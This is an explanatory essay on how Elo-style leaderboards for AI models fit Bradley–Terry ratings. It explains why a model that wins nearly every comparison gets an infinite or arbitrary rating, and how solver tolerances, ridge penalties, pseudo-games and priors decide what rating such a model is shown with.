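# Rating models that win nearly every comparison on Elo-style leaderboards

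## How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

Several public leaderboards rank AI models by having people, or other AI models, compare two answers at a time. The best known is Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023 as a website called Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, first named LMArena. A visitor sees two answers to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. Arena calculates a rating for every model from millions of these votes. Most people call these four-digit ratings Elo ratings, after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the chess rating system.

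Elo-style ratings work well for closely matched models. When one model wins nearly every comparison, it is clearly ahead, but the way a leaderboard converts votes into ratings leaves the size of its lead very uncertain.

### Casting a vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A user types any prompt, the site passes it to two anonymous models, and the user votes for one answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Users who can't decide may keep chatting until they prefer one model. The designers chose comparisons over marks out of ten because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to grade by the same standard. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the rankings.

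Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that thin out prompts many users repeat (about 10% of submitted votes), remove conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and drop users whose voting looks arbitrary. This filtering matters much more for a model that loses one in a hundred comparisons than for one that loses half, because a few careless votes could make up most of the stronger model's losses.

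In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its fit to keep the biases out of the models' ratings.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the fit

The fit rests on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a single number, its strength θ, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

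P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives it 88%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. These chances depend only on the difference, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, and whoever fits the model has to choose a reference point. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's strength to zero.

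The formula is easier to think about in odds. The odds of A beating B are e^(θA − θB), and odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula puts A's odds against C at 9 to 1, even if no one has compared A with C. This lets a leaderboard rate hundreds of models without testing every pair.

Fitting means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. This is done with logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each vote becomes one row of a table with one column per model. The row has +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second model's column, and 0 everywhere else. With four models a, b, c and d, a vote between a and c becomes (1, 0, −1, 0). The strengths are the regression's coefficients, so multiplying the row by them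 gives θa − θc, the difference used in the formula. This coding is now common. *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, uses it, as does *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026).

What does the best-fitting set of strengths look like? Take one vote between models i and j. Write y = 1 if i won and y = 0 if it lost, and let p be the formula's probability that i wins. The vote contributes

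y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. Now raise θi a little. The term log p goes up at the rate 1 − p, and log(1 − p) goes down at the rate p, so the contribution changes at the rate y(1 − p) − (1 − y)p, which simplifies to y − p. Add this up over all the votes that involve model i. At the maximum the total must be zero, so

sum of y = sum of p, or: observed wins = expected wins.

The fitted ratings make expected wins equal observed wins for every model at once. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton, a programmer who rewrote the leaderboard's code, prints a program that computes the difference between the two as outcomes minus probabilities. *RankJudge* (2026), which rates AI judges, reaches the same condition with a different algorithm. It repeatedly divides each player's total wins by a sum over that player's opponents, and the results stop changing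 only when expected and observed wins agree.

The match is between totals. Suppose three models meet 100 times per pair, and A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 80 times. A has 150 wins, B has 100 and C has 50. The fit places A 0.756 above B, and B 0.756 above C. That gives A an expected 68.1 wins against B and 81.9 against C. Neither figure matches the record of its own pair, but they add up to 150. (Arena has since 2025 given extra weight to votes from rarer match-ups, so on its boards the totals that have to agree are weighted ones.)

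The Bradley–Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so ties need a convention. The usual one sets y = 0.5, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. The regression routine that LMSYS used accepted only 0 and 1. According to Clayton, LMSYS therefore duplicated every row and changed only the ties, marking each as a win in one copy and a loss in the other. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) splits a tie into two rows of weight one half, which has the same effect. As a result, a model with 98 wins and 2 ties against some opponent gets the same rating as a model with 99 wins and 1 loss.

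### Online Elo and the change of December 2023

Chatbot Arena started out with a different calculation. Its first table, which Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published after a week of voting, rated nine models from 4,700 votes using Elo's own method. That method never looks at the whole record. It keeps a running rating for each player and adjusts it after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

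Here S is the player's actual score (1, 0.5 or 0) and K is a constant that sets the step size. E is the expected score, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with 10 in place of e and the strengths rescaled to match.

The two methods share an assumption about how strength produces wins, and they tend towards the same answer. With K = 20, a favourite with a predicted win rate of 99% gains 0.2 points for each win and drops 19.8 for each defeat, so its rating holds steady if it wins 99 times for every defeat. Its expected and observed wins are then equal, as they are in the batch fit.

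Unlike the batch fit, the running version depends on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000, with K = 20, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,010 and becomes the slight favourite, so it loses a little more than 10 points in the second game and ends at 999.4. If A loses first, it ends at 1,000.6. The batch fit gives them equal ratings in both cases. These discrepancies add up over thousands of votes and dozens of models, and *am-ELO* (2025) attributes much of the inconsistency in Elo ratings of AI models to them. The choice of K also matters because it determines how much a single win or loss moves the rankings, as University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out.

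LMSYS ran into both problems. It noticed from the start that the ratings varied considerably, and it tried to find a K that would keep them stable while letting new models climb quickly. Eventually it settled on shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders and calculating Elo scores for each. This gave steady ratings, but the uncertainty ranges from the same shuffles were too wide. LMSYS announced in its December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update that it was switching to the Bradley–Terry fit.

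LMSYS argued that AI leaderboards differ from chess. Chess players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and a federation needs a rule that it can apply game by game. LMSYS had a complete record of votes, and most of the models it rated did not change, so it saw no reason for the order of the votes to affect the ratings. The two methods produced very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings.

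LMSYS had to make one correction because its ratings assume that models do not change. It had been pooling the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the older version was rated 1201 and the newer one 1152. LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older version, the users themselves had changed, or the comparison was unfair because the older version had never been matched against the models added after July. It brought the older version back to collect more votes.

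LMArena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula but still reports them on the Elo scale. In January 2026 it was still telling visitors that each vote updates the scores through "the Elo rating system", although its current FAQ names Bradley–Terry. *Arena-Rank*, the code that LMArena released and uses for its leaderboards, fits both the Bradley–Terry formula and an extended version that corrects for style, such as the length and formatting of an answer.

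### From win rates to rating gaps

On the Elo scale a gap of 400 points stands for odds of 10 to 1. To get there from a strength θ, multiply by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7, and add any constant. Arena describes its own version of this step, multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, as "purely cosmetic". (A multiplier of 400 is right for strengths in powers of 10. Strengths in powers of e, as in the formula above, need 173.7.)

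The constant added to every rating is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses 1,500, while *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents that play games against each other, sets the weakest model's rating to zero. A rating of 1,500 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does a ratio of two ratings. Arena's image board of late November 2026 lists its best open model at "86% of the frontier score". If that is a ratio of ratings, subtracting 1,000 points from every model would change it to about 53% without changing any predicted vote.

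Gaps do have a meaning. If A beats B with probability p, then

gap = 400·log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Win rate | Odds | Rating gap | Points per extra percentage point, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 | 7 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 191 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 382 | 19 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 512 | 37 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 798 | 175 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1,200 | 1,739 |

The last column shows why models that win nearly every comparison are hard to rate. Its values come from the slope of the formula, 1.737 / (p(1 − p)) rating points per percentage point. Near the middle of the range, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so a percentage point is worth about 7 rating points. At 99%, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, and a percentage point is worth about 175. Each slope is exact only at a single point, and near the top the slope changes so quickly that a full percentage-point step can give a very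 different figure. Going from 98% to 99% adds 122 points, and going from 99% to 100% adds infinitely many.

Suppose a model has met one opponent 1,000 times. Going from 500 wins to 505 raises the rating gap between them by about 3.5 points, while going from 990 to 995 raises it by 121. Four more wins, to 999, add another 280. Above a win rate of about 90%, the rating is in effect a count of losses on a logarithmic scale, where cutting losses to a tenth adds roughly 400 points. A rating based on only one or two losses is therefore very noisy.

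### Where lopsided records occur

These problems do not currently affect the top of Arena's main board, where the models are rated so closely that the difficulty is telling them apart. On the text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, with 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first at 1,527 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth at 1,501. A gap of 26 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 54%. (If a board corrects for style, this rate applies to two answers of similar style, so the raw share of votes can differ.) *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reprinted the following week's figures, which show the same two scores, with a margin of 10 points either way on the leader's.

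Gaps are large further down the text board. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, had 1,305 points, 222 below the leader, which would be expected to beat it 78% of the time. More than 130 models ranked lower. Most of the last places belong to models from 2023. Vicuna 13B, which led the first table, is now 393rd. StableLM, which came last in that table, 311 points behind Vicuna, is last again in 427th place. Many of these models were retired long ago and can collect no new votes, so voters cannot have compared them with a 2026 model. The rating gap between an old model and a new one then depends entirely on chains of comparisons through other models, with the odds multiplied along each chain.

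Ratings are more spread out on image and coding boards. In the Art category of the image board that Arena (2026) published on 29 November, first and tenth place were 127 points apart, and a cheap model called P-Image trailed the leader by 382, so it would be expected to lose nine comparisons in ten. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 led the image board by more than 240 points, the widest margin in that board's history according to Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026). On a rival board, Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, the first model is 513 points above the 79th, which gives it an expected win rate of about 95%. On the web development board that Arena (2026) published on 5 June, Claude Opus 4.7 was 366 points above Granite 4.1 8B, for an expected win rate of 89%. By late November, the top ten models on that board spanned 77 points, three times the spread of the text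 board's top ten.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.2 leading the next model by 107 points on a scale that looks just like the others. That lead doesn't belong in this list because Arena computes the index from signals in more than a million working sessions with AI agents, such as whether the task got done and whether the user complained. No one compared two answers, so the conversion table doesn't apply.

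Near-perfect records probably come up most easily in small tournaments with an AI judge, which researchers run because they are cheap. For example, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks models on fact-checking by the verdicts of AI evaluators. It first uses online Elo, then adds a Bradley–Terry fit because the order of the match-ups affected the Elo scores. Such a tournament may set a frontier model against much weaker ones, with a few dozen comparisons per pair. A model with a true win rate of 99% has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 comparisons without a loss.

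## Why an unbeaten model has no finite rating

Suppose model A beats model B in all five of their votes. If A wins each vote with probability p, the probability of this record is p^5, which is 0.59 at p = 0.9, 0.95 at p = 0.99 and 0.995 at p = 0.999. It keeps rising until p = 1, which is therefore the maximum likelihood estimate. In the Bradley–Terry formula, only an infinite rating gap gives a win rate of exactly 1. Glickman (2026) uses this example in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* and remarks that five games are too few to justify a probability of exactly 1.

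The rule that expected wins must equal observed wins gives the same result. A has five observed wins, but any finite gap gives it fewer than five expected wins, so a wider gap always fits better. The gap is infinite whether A wins one vote out of one or 5,000 out of 5,000, though the second record is much better evidence that A is far ahead.

### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford worked out exactly which records have a unique finite fit. For every way of splitting the models into two non-empty groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other. If this condition holds, exactly one set of strengths maximizes the likelihood, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them. If it fails for even one split, no unique finite set exists.

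Ford's condition is easier to picture as a graph with a dot for each model and, for each vote, an arrow from the winner to the loser. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, notes that the condition holds when the graph is strongly connected, meaning that a path of arrows leads from every dot to every other dot. Three votes can be enough for three models. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the arrows form a loop, and the fit gives all three the same rating.

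In *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, Yan (2014) distinguishes strong connection from the weaker condition that a chain of comparisons links every two models. Strong connection fails if one model has never lost, even if every pair on the board has thousands of votes.

Hunter's argument shows why the condition is necessary. Suppose group A has won every vote against group B. Adding about 120 rating points to each model in A doubles its odds against every model in B. Gaps inside each group stay the same, so votes within the groups are as probable as before, but every vote between the groups becomes more probable because A won them all. The whole record therefore becomes more probable. The same change can be made to any finite set of ratings, so no finite set can be the best one.

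The condition is also sufficient. When ratings are spread very far apart, there must be a large gap between two neighbouring models in the ranking. If the condition holds, some model below the gap has beaten one above it, and these ratings make that vote almost impossible. The probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of its votes, none of which is above 1, so one nearly impossible vote pushes the whole product towards zero. The best ratings must therefore lie in a bounded region, where a continuous function always reaches a maximum. Hunter also proves that the log-likelihood is strictly concave, or dome-shaped, so it has only one peak.

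How many votes does it take to satisfy the condition? It generally holds for large, well-connected sets of comparisons, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Lopsided models need far more votes, though. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simpler check that is stricter than Ford's: comparisons link all the models, and every pair that has met has at least one win each way. With n models, at least L votes per compared pair, and odds of κ to 1 between the strongest and the weakest, a record passes this check with a probability of at least

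1 − n(n − 1)·(κ/(1 + κ))^L

For ten models with odds of 3 to 1 between the extremes, 27 votes per pair guarantee a 95% chance of passing. With odds of 99 to 1, the same guarantee requires about 750 votes per pair. The bound is conservative because it uses the most lopsided pair's odds for every pair.

### Which gaps survive

Statisticians use the word separation for a record in which some group of models never loses to the rest. Separation doesn't ruin every rating on the board. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show how to tell which gaps the votes still determine. For any two models i and j, follow the arrows:

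- If paths lead both ways, the gap is finite and the votes determine it.
- If a path leads from i to j but none leads back, the fitted chance that i beats j is 1, and the gap is infinite.
- If no path leads either way, the gap is arbitrary, because every value fits the votes equally well.

Votes with a fitted probability of 1 then drop out of the calculation, and an ordinary fit to the remaining votes gives finite gaps within each group. Butler and Whelan find the paths with a standard algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of models. For the 427 models on Arena's text board, that is about 78 million steps, few enough that a leaderboard can run this test before every update.

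An unbeaten model's rating is infinitely far above that of every model it can reach by arrows. The gaps among the other models usually stay finite, and the unbeaten model's votes don't affect them. Even if it beat one opponent ten times and another a thousand times, those wins don't change the gap between the two opponents. If a board has two unbeaten models that have never met, the gap between them is arbitrary, so we can't tell from the votes which is better.

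**A winless model** has the opposite problem, a rating infinitely far below those of the models that can reach it. Sports statisticians meet this case regularly. Yan gives the 2008 American football season, in which the Detroit Lions won no games, as an example where the ordinary fit fails. Hunter had the same problem with the 2002 NASCAR season, using a version of the formula for races with many drivers. Four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered, so Hunter removed them and fitted the other 83.

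**A group that always beats another group** is harder to spot. In an example from Butler and Whelan, teams a and b play twice and win one game each, and so do c and d. The only other game is between a and c, and a wins. Every team has at least one win and one loss, so a search for unbeaten or winless teams would find none, but neither c nor d has beaten a or b. The fit rates a and b equally and c and d equally, but the single game between a and c puts the first pair infinitely far above the second, even though b never played c or d.

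**Groups that never met** pose a different problem. Without the game between a and c, the two pairs have no connection. Glickman lists this among the failures that produce infinite gaps, but by Butler and Whelan's rule the gap is arbitrary, so zero fits the results as well as 5,000 points in either direction. One vote between the groups would link them, but a finite gap would require at least one win each way or a tie.

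Butler and Whelan still rank all the teams. They average each team's fitted chances of beating each of the others, counting an arbitrary chance as one half. In the example with the game between a and c, this gives a and b 0.833 each, and c and d 0.167 each.

### One loss or one tie

If the other models satisfy Ford's condition among themselves, one loss is enough to bring an unbeaten model's rating down from infinity. Where it lands depends on how many wins the model has by then. Against opponents that are all equally strong, 100 votes give these gaps, with ties counted as half-wins:

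| Record | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 100 wins | infinite |
| 99 wins, 1 tie | 920 |
| 99 wins, 1 loss | 798 |
| 98 wins, 1 tie, 1 loss | 727 |
| 98 wins, 2 losses | 676 |
| 95 wins, 5 losses | 512 |

Turning one win into a loss lowers an unbeaten model's rating by an infinite number of points. The same change lowers the rating of a model with a single tie by 193 points, and that of a model with a single loss by 122. The drop after a first loss stays nearly as large with more votes. A model with 999 wins and one loss is rated 1,200, and a second loss lowers it to 1,079, even though that loss is only one vote in a thousand.

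The rating gap depends just as much on when the first loss comes. A model that wins 19 votes and loses the 20th gets a gap of 512 points, while one that wins 199 and loses the 200th gets a gap of 920. If a filter for careless voters deletes that one loss, the gap is infinite again.

A tie gives an unbeaten model a finite rating because, under the usual convention, it counts as half a win and half a loss for each model, which puts an arrow in each direction between them. A "both are bad" vote can have the same effect when the code counts such votes as ties.

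Whether a tie gives an unbeaten model a finite rating depends on how ties are counted. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the formula treats a tie as a third outcome and adds a parameter, ν, for how common ties are. Butler and Whelan's rules for this version imply that 99 wins and one tie between two models still leave the gap infinite, because raising ν and the gap together keeps the predicted share of ties at 1% while the predicted share of losses goes to zero. On a leaderboard with more models, votes among the others can keep ν from growing without limit, and then one tie is enough to make the gap finite.

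### What the software prints

Leaderboards show a finite rating for an unbeaten model because the fitting program stops before it finds a maximum. The program increases the log-likelihood step by step until the slope falls below a set tolerance or it reaches its step limit. For an unbeaten model, the slope gets arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, so the program reports the rating it had reached when it stopped.

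Each win contributes a slope of 1 − p. If there are only two models and the program stops when the average slope per vote falls to 0.0001, it stops at a predicted win rate of 99.99%, which is a gap of 1,600 points. With a tolerance of one in a million the gap is 2,400 points, and with one in 100 million it is 3,200. A real program moves in finite steps and will overshoot these values a little. Making the tolerance ten times smaller adds 400 points to the printed lead, regardless of the number of wins.

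These settings vary between programs. LMSYS used the logistic regression routine from scikit-learn, a Python library. scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.linear_model._logistic* sets a default tolerance of 0.0001 and a default limit of 100 steps. It also applies a penalty by default, which keeps ratings finite, so an unbeaten model lacks a finite rating only when someone switches the penalty off.

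The rating can also depend on how many rounds the fitting procedure is allowed to run. In the procedure that Ford published, each round replaces a model's strength, written as π = e^θ, with its total wins divided by a sum over its opponents. If an unbeaten model has n wins in n votes and its opponents are held at π = 1, the new value is n / (n/(π + 1)), or π + 1. Starting from 1, the model reaches 101 after 100 rounds, a gap of 802 points, and 1,001 after 1,000 rounds, a gap of 1,200. Because n cancels out, five wins again give the same rating as 5,000. Butler and Whelan write that when such a procedure hits its limit, the reason is usually that the estimates don't exist.

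Some arenas have fitted their ratings without a penalty, including Chatbot Arena in March 2024. This emerged when a user asked why the published ratings differed slightly from those the public code produced (eduagarcia, in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*). A maintainer traced the difference to the solver. Tightening its tolerance to one in 100 million moved the top five models by less than half a point each. The data held 511,252 votes and no model near the top was unbeaten, so there was a peak to find, and the solver had stopped just short of it. By the calculation above, the same change from the default tolerance would have moved an unbeaten model by about 1,600 points. Refitting with a tighter tolerance is therefore a useful test, and any rating that moves by hundreds of points should be distrusted.

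The code of BigCodeArena, a platform where people vote on programs written by AI models, also turns the penalty off. It sets a tolerance of one in a million and a limit of 1,000 steps. If one of two models has won all five votes between them, the code's output depends on which side of the screen the winner was on.

If the winner was always on the left, every outcome has the code 1. The program checks for one-sided data of this kind, skips the fit and gives every model 1,000 points, so the unbeaten model ties with the one it has beaten five times. If the winner was on the right at least once but not every time, the data contain both 1s and 0s, the check passes and the fit goes ahead. A solver that stops at an average slope of one in a million would then put the winner about 5,500 points ahead. (The figure is not 2,400 because the code multiplies natural-log strengths by 400 instead of 173.7,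 which also turns the gap for a 99% win rate from 798 into 1,838.)

When groups of models have never been compared with each other, the software can converge to a maximum, but it is one of infinitely many. scikit-learn picks the one with the smallest coefficients and gives no warning, as the developer Mueller (2019) explained to users in *No convergence warning in logistic regression*. On a leaderboard, this choice gives each group the same average rating. The best model in a weak group can then appear equal to the best in a strong one, and the table would not show that no votes support the comparison.

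### An unbeaten run under online Elo

Online Elo never breaks down like this, because it doesn't look for a maximum. Each win adds fewer points than the last, but the unbeaten model never stops climbing, and its rating is finite at every moment. If its opponent's rating stays fixed and both start level, the gap grows like this:

| Straight wins | Gap with K = 4 | Gap with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 154 | 405 |
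| 1,000 | 529 | 819 |
| 10,000 | 942 | 1,224 |

Here the size of the lead depends on the choice of K instead of the solver's tolerance. After 1,000 straight wins, the same model leads by 529 points with one K and 819 with another, and the votes don't support one figure over the other. Most online Elo code also lowers the opponent's rating as the winner's rises, which changes the lead again. With K = 4 and only two models, the lead after 1,000 wins is then about 655 points.

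The problem is easy to miss because these numbers look reasonable. A gap of 529 points implies that the model will lose one vote in 22. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 wins in a row would be about one in 10^20. The rating is low only because K = 4 limits its gain to at most 4 points per vote, and to less than a fifth of a point once the gap has passed 529.

Online Elo ratings also barely change after the first loss. With K = 4, a loss after 1,000 straight wins lowers the model's rating by 3.8 points, to about 525. In the batch fit, the same loss reduces the gap from infinity to 1,200.

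## How penalties and priors set the rating of an unbeaten model

Leaderboards usually give an unbeaten model a finite rating through regularization. They add a penalty, a prior or invented votes to the log-likelihood, which then has a peak even if one model never loses. The votes alone don't determine where that peak lies. If a board has only two models and A has won all 100 votes against B, A's lead can be anywhere from 680 points to more than 1,700, depending on the method.

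### The ridge penalty

A ridge penalty subtracts λΣθ² from the log-likelihood. The penalty grows as ratings move away from zero, and λ sets its strength. For two models whose ratings differ by d, the penalty is smallest when A is rated d/2 and B is rated −d/2, which gives a penalty of λd²/2.

A's wins push the gap up at the rate 100(1 − p), where p is the fitted chance that A wins a vote. The penalty pulls it back at the rate λd. The fitted gap is the one at which the two balance:

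100(1 − p) = λd

The left side is A's expected number of losses in 100 votes under the fitted model. A had none, so the ridge penalty in effect fits the model as if A had lost λd of them. With λ = 1/2, which is scikit-learn's default, the solution is d = 3.91, a lead of 680 points, and λd is 1.96 losses. With λ = 0.01 the lead is 1,256 points, and with λ = 0.001 it is 1,613.

Ridge can also be read as a prior in which each strength comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ). Maximizing the penalized likelihood gives the most probable ratings under that prior. For λ = 1/2 the standard deviation is 1, or 174 rating points, which is a believable spread for a leaderboard. For λ = 0.01 it is 1,228 points. If ratings varied that much, the stronger model would win more than 99% of the time in almost two thirds of all pairs. I doubt anyone who sets λ = 0.01 believes this.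 A penalty that small is there to make the program converge, and it does nothing else for most models on a board, but it determines the rating of an unbeaten one.

### Invented votes

Glickman proposes two alternatives that are easier to explain to people who don't think in penalties. One adds pseudo-games: every pair of models gets δ extra wins in each direction, where δ can be a fraction. A's record against B becomes 100 + δ wins and δ losses, and an ordinary fit gives

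gap = 400·log₁₀((100 + δ)/δ)

That is 802 points with δ = 1 and 921 with δ = 1/2. Dividing δ by 10 adds about 400 points.

The other approach adds a phantom player, an imaginary opponent whose strength is fixed at zero. Each real model gets ρ wins and ρ losses against it. In the regression table, a comparison with the phantom is a row with +1 in the real model's column and 0 everywhere else, so standard software can fit the ratings. The phantom also provides the reference point that a leaderboard would otherwise have to choose.

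Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, arrives at the same formula with ρ = 1 from a different starting point. He assumes that before any votes, a player's chance of beating an average player is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Written in terms of π = e^θ, this prior is proportional to

π/(1 + π) × 1/(1 + π)

which is the probability of one win and one loss against an opponent with π = 1. For the 100–0 record it gives 830 points. That is slightly more than pseudo-games with δ = 1 because the invented loss is to a player halfway between A and B, and such a loss is less surprising than one to B.

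The statistician David Firth developed his 1993 correction to reduce bias in maximum likelihood estimates, which in logistic regression tend to lie too far from zero in small samples. His method removes the largest part of that bias by adding a term to the log-likelihood. The term is half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the votes determine the ratings. With two models and n votes, the information about the gap is n·p(1 − p). Half its logarithm is, apart from a constant, ½·log p + ½·log(1 − p), which is what half a win and half a loss would add to the log-likelihood. So Firth's method gives the same 921 points as δ = 1/2.

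On a larger board, Firth's correction works like adding one invented vote for each free rating. These votes are split evenly between wins and losses and concentrated where real votes are few. For Arena's 427 text models, that would be like adding 426 votes to the 9.2 million real ones. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which rates texts by pairwise comparison, lists both bias reduction and penalties as common treatments for small samples and separation.

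Yan adds a small number ε to each side's wins over the other, but only for pairs that have met. With two models, this is the same as Glickman's pseudo-games. For the 2008 American football season, Yan used ε = 0.329, which came from a formula based on the number of teams. That value would put A 994 points ahead.

Here are all the answers for the same 100 votes:

| Method | A's lead | Losses expected in 100 votes |
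|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1/2 | 680 | 1.96 |
| Pseudo-games, δ = 1 | 802 | 0.98 |
| Newman's prior, or a phantom with ρ = 1 | 830 | 0.83 |
| Pseudo-games, δ = 1/2, or Firth | 921 | 0.50 |
| Yan, ε = 0.329 | 994 | 0.33 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 1,256 | 0.07 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001 | 1,613 | 0.009 |
| No regularization | infinite | 0 |

The right-hand column is the easiest way to compare the methods. For an unbeaten model, each one amounts to adding, by choice, a fraction of an assumed loss, or one or two assumed losses.

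### How the pull changes with the gap

When models are close together, ridge and invented votes do nearly the same thing. Glickman shows this by expanding the pseudo-game penalty around a gap of zero:

log p(1 − p) = −2·log 2 − d²/4 + smaller terms

The d² term is a ridge penalty. Adding pseudo-games of size δ between every pair of J models is equivalent to a ridge penalty with λ of about δJ/4, and adding a phantom player is equivalent to one with λ of about ρ/4.

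With two models, then, δ = 1 should match λ = 1/2, and after a single vote it does. One win gives A a lead of 120 points with pseudo-games and 117 with ridge. But the ridge pull is λd, which grows with the gap without limit, while the pull from pseudo-games is δ(2p − 1), which can never exceed δ. As A's unbeaten run continues, the two drift apart:

| A's record | Pseudo-games, δ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 1/2 |
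|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 120 | 117 |
| 100–0 | 802 | 680 |
| 1,000–0 | 1,200 | 1,014 |
| 10,000–0 | 1,600 | 1,363 |

Two people could check that their settings give similar ratings to ordinary models and still publish leads for the best model that differ by over 200 points.

Some penalties pull ratings together with the same force however far apart they are. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, penalize the absolute differences between ratings, which gives groups of players with similar ability identical ratings. In the 100–0 example, applying this penalty to the strengths with a weight of 1 gives A 798 points, the same as 99 wins and one loss would give without a penalty.

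### When weaker models join the board

A ridge penalty pulls every rating towards the average rating on the leaderboard. Adding weak models lowers that average, which leaves the top model further above it and increases the pull on that model's rating.

Suppose ten weak models join A and B. None of them ever meets A, and each loses 90 of its 100 votes against B. Nothing in these votes bears on how A compares with B, but most of the methods change A's lead over B anyway:

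| Method | A's lead over B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1/2 | 680 | 528 |
| Pseudo-games for every pair, δ = 1 | 802 | 373 |
| Pseudo-games only for pairs that have met, ε = 1 | 802 | 802 |
| Phantom player, ρ = 1 | 830 | 799 |

Under ridge, A goes from 340 points above the average to 793, and the number of losses counted against it rises from 1.96 to 4.56. Pseudo-games for every pair hurt A's rating even more because they give A an invented loss to each of the ten newcomers, and a loss to a very weak model is strong evidence against A. The phantom player also moves relative to the roster, but the effect is small because its pull cannot exceed ρ.

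Yan's version does not change the lead, and he designed it partly to avoid this kind of problem. An earlier method by Conner and Grant added ε to every pair, as Glickman's pseudo-games do, and Yan found that its ranking could depend on ε. In his example, player 1 beats player 2 in two games out of three, player 4 beats player 3 in two out of three, and player 1 beats player 4 in the only game between the two pairs. The earlier method ranks player 2 above player 4 when ε = 0.1 but below player 4 when ε = 0.5. When Yan adds ε only to pairs that have met, the order is the same for every value he tried, from 0.001 to 2.

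Over that range of ε, the order of the players stays the same, but player 1's lead over player 4 falls from 1,200 points to 70. Yan calls the ranking robust, which it is in this example, but the ratings don't establish how far ahead player 1 is.

Yan's method also does not compare groups that have never met. He considers this correct because there is no basis for ranking one group against the other. Ridge and the phantom player do compare such groups, by assuming that both are centred on the same point. Glickman recommends the phantom player for anchoring poorly connected competitors to a common scale. He also suggests using several phantoms of different fixed strengths, which might suit a board with a long tail of old models better than a single phantom in the middle of the scale.

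### Summed and averaged losses

Software packages differ in what λ multiplies. In the examples so far, the penalty is applied to the log-likelihood summed over all votes. That sum grows with the number of votes and the penalty doesn't, so the penalty has less effect as votes accumulate. If A wins 9,900 votes against B and loses 100, the ordinary fit gives a gap of 798 points, and a ridge penalty with λ = 1/2 lowers it only to 794.

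Other programs divide the log-likelihood by the number of votes before applying the penalty, so the penalty's relative weight stays the same as votes accumulate. A setting of 0.005 on this averaged scale equals λ = 1/2 for the 100–0 record and gives 680 points, and it gives the same 680 points for 1,000–0 and 10,000–0. For 9,900 wins and 100 losses it gives 618 instead of 798, and a million more votes at the same win rate would not bring the rating closer to 798.

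This makes published settings hard to compare. For a baseball example, Glickman used glmnet, an R package that averages the loss and halves the penalty. His value of 0.01, over 2,430 games, corresponds to a λ of about 12 on the summed scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* also uses 0.01, but on the summed scale, so its penalty is about 1,200 times weaker.

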